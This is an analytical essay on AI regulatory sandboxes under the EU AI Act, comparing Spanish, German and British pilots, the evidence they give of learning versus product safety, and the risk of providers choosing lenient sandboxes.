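Few sandboxes under the AI Act have had time to achieve anything. By Ahern's count, which the European Parliamentary Research Service dates to August 2025, Spain was the only member state with a working one. Five others were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans. These figures cover only 26 of the 27 member states. The count is now 16 months old, and a newer one is hard to find. The deadline is August 2027, so countries without a sandbox are not late.

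Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. The experience helped AESIA publish guides in December 2025 that any provider can use. The guides are good evidence that the authority learned something and passed it on. They explain how to comply with the Act, but don't show that the 12 systems now make fewer errors.

Bundesnetzagentur drew lessons about procedure from the German pilot. It recommends admitting projects whose legal questions matter to other companies and can't simply be answered by a lawyer. The product should be advanced enough to test but still open to changes, and the authority should check that usable test data exist before admitting it. Procedures should stay flexible because companies take part voluntarily. The two companies in the pilot received recommendations, and the project produced a roadmap for combining the AI Act with the rules on medical devices. The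 project included no technical tests, so it could not show whether either product became safer.

Britain's AI Airlock has published more measurements. Its second phase received 51 applications and selected seven products, three of which went through tests as well as workshops. One of those three was TORTUS, which turns conversations between doctors and patients into notes. Signs that the tool had gone beyond its intended purpose, for example from documentation into diagnosis, appeared in about 39% of its real-world notes without active guardrails and 20% with them.

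This is the clearest sign from the three countries of a safer product, but one note in five still went beyond the intended purpose, and the figures don't show how many of those notes could have harmed a patient. MHRA reports that the guardrail against manipulation worked in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because the users weren't trying to manipulate the tool. The improvement may therefore have come mainly from a second safeguard, which removes invented content, although the report doesn't separate the two effects. The Airlock kept its real-world tests apart from decisions about patients' care, so they could not measure harm.

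An independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found that participants were very satisfied but wanted the findings turned into clearer guidance. Technical experts thought testing should last 6 to 12 months instead of about five. The evaluation examined participants' experience, the programme's delivery and what MHRA learned, but not patient safety. MHRA notes on its web page that neither the second report nor its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), which covers four earlier case studies, is formal guidance.

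These projects and the EUSAiR start-up, whose assistant resisted known attacks better after a repair, provide much more evidence of learning than of safety. Authorities could gather more evidence of safety by testing each product on unseen items when it enters and leaves the sandbox.

They would also need a comparison with products that stayed outside the sandbox, because companies may improve their products anyway. If authorities admit the most promising applicants, a simple comparison would make the sandbox look more effective than it is. Spain had far more applicants than places, so a similar programme could choose among the suitable ones by lottery and later test the products of both those admitted and those left out. A single country would have too few products for a firm answer, but several could combine their results.

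### Whether providers will pick the most lenient sandbox

The European Parliamentary Research Service warns about the temptation to pick the least demanding sandbox. The implementing regulation could increase that temptation because its recitals call for mutual recognition of results, so a report from an easy sandbox may be worth as much as one from a strict sandbox.

Suppose one authority tests a tool on 700 urgent letters and requires the lower end of the interval to reach 90%. Another uses 100 letters and accepts any measured sensitivity of at least 90%. Both could honestly report that they had required 90%, but a tool with a true sensitivity of 89% has less than a 1% chance of passing the first test and about a 45% chance of passing the second.

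The worry is still a prediction, since providers could hardly shop around while only Spain had a working sandbox. The EU has three main replies to it:

- **Common templates.** All authorities should use the same criteria and forms. This makes reports easier to compare, but two authorities can enter very different pass marks in the same form.
- **Joint sandboxes.** Countries can meet their obligation together, under an agreement such as a memorandum of understanding. This removes the choice between the countries that join, but not the choice between them and the rest.
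- **The Council recommendation.** The principles that member states agreed in December 2026 cover conditions for taking part, exit strategies and procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The Brussels Times reports that they also encourage joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes.

The Commission's recommendation will probably do less for AI than for other fields. The Commission's press release, in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), describes a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The AI Act already covers AI sandboxes, so the recommendation can affect them only indirectly. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, writes that the proposal looks like modest, non-binding coordination but argues that it could help build a shared European innovation culture.

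Detailed exit reports would help more. If a notified body can see the number of letters and the pass mark, it can give a weak test little weight, as the words "to a reasonable extent" allow.

The sandboxes also need testing. Medical laboratories use external quality assessment, in which an organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results. The regulation's recitals provide for an evaluation of the sandboxes, possibly by an independent body. That body could send every national sandbox the same tool with planted faults and publish which sandboxes found them.
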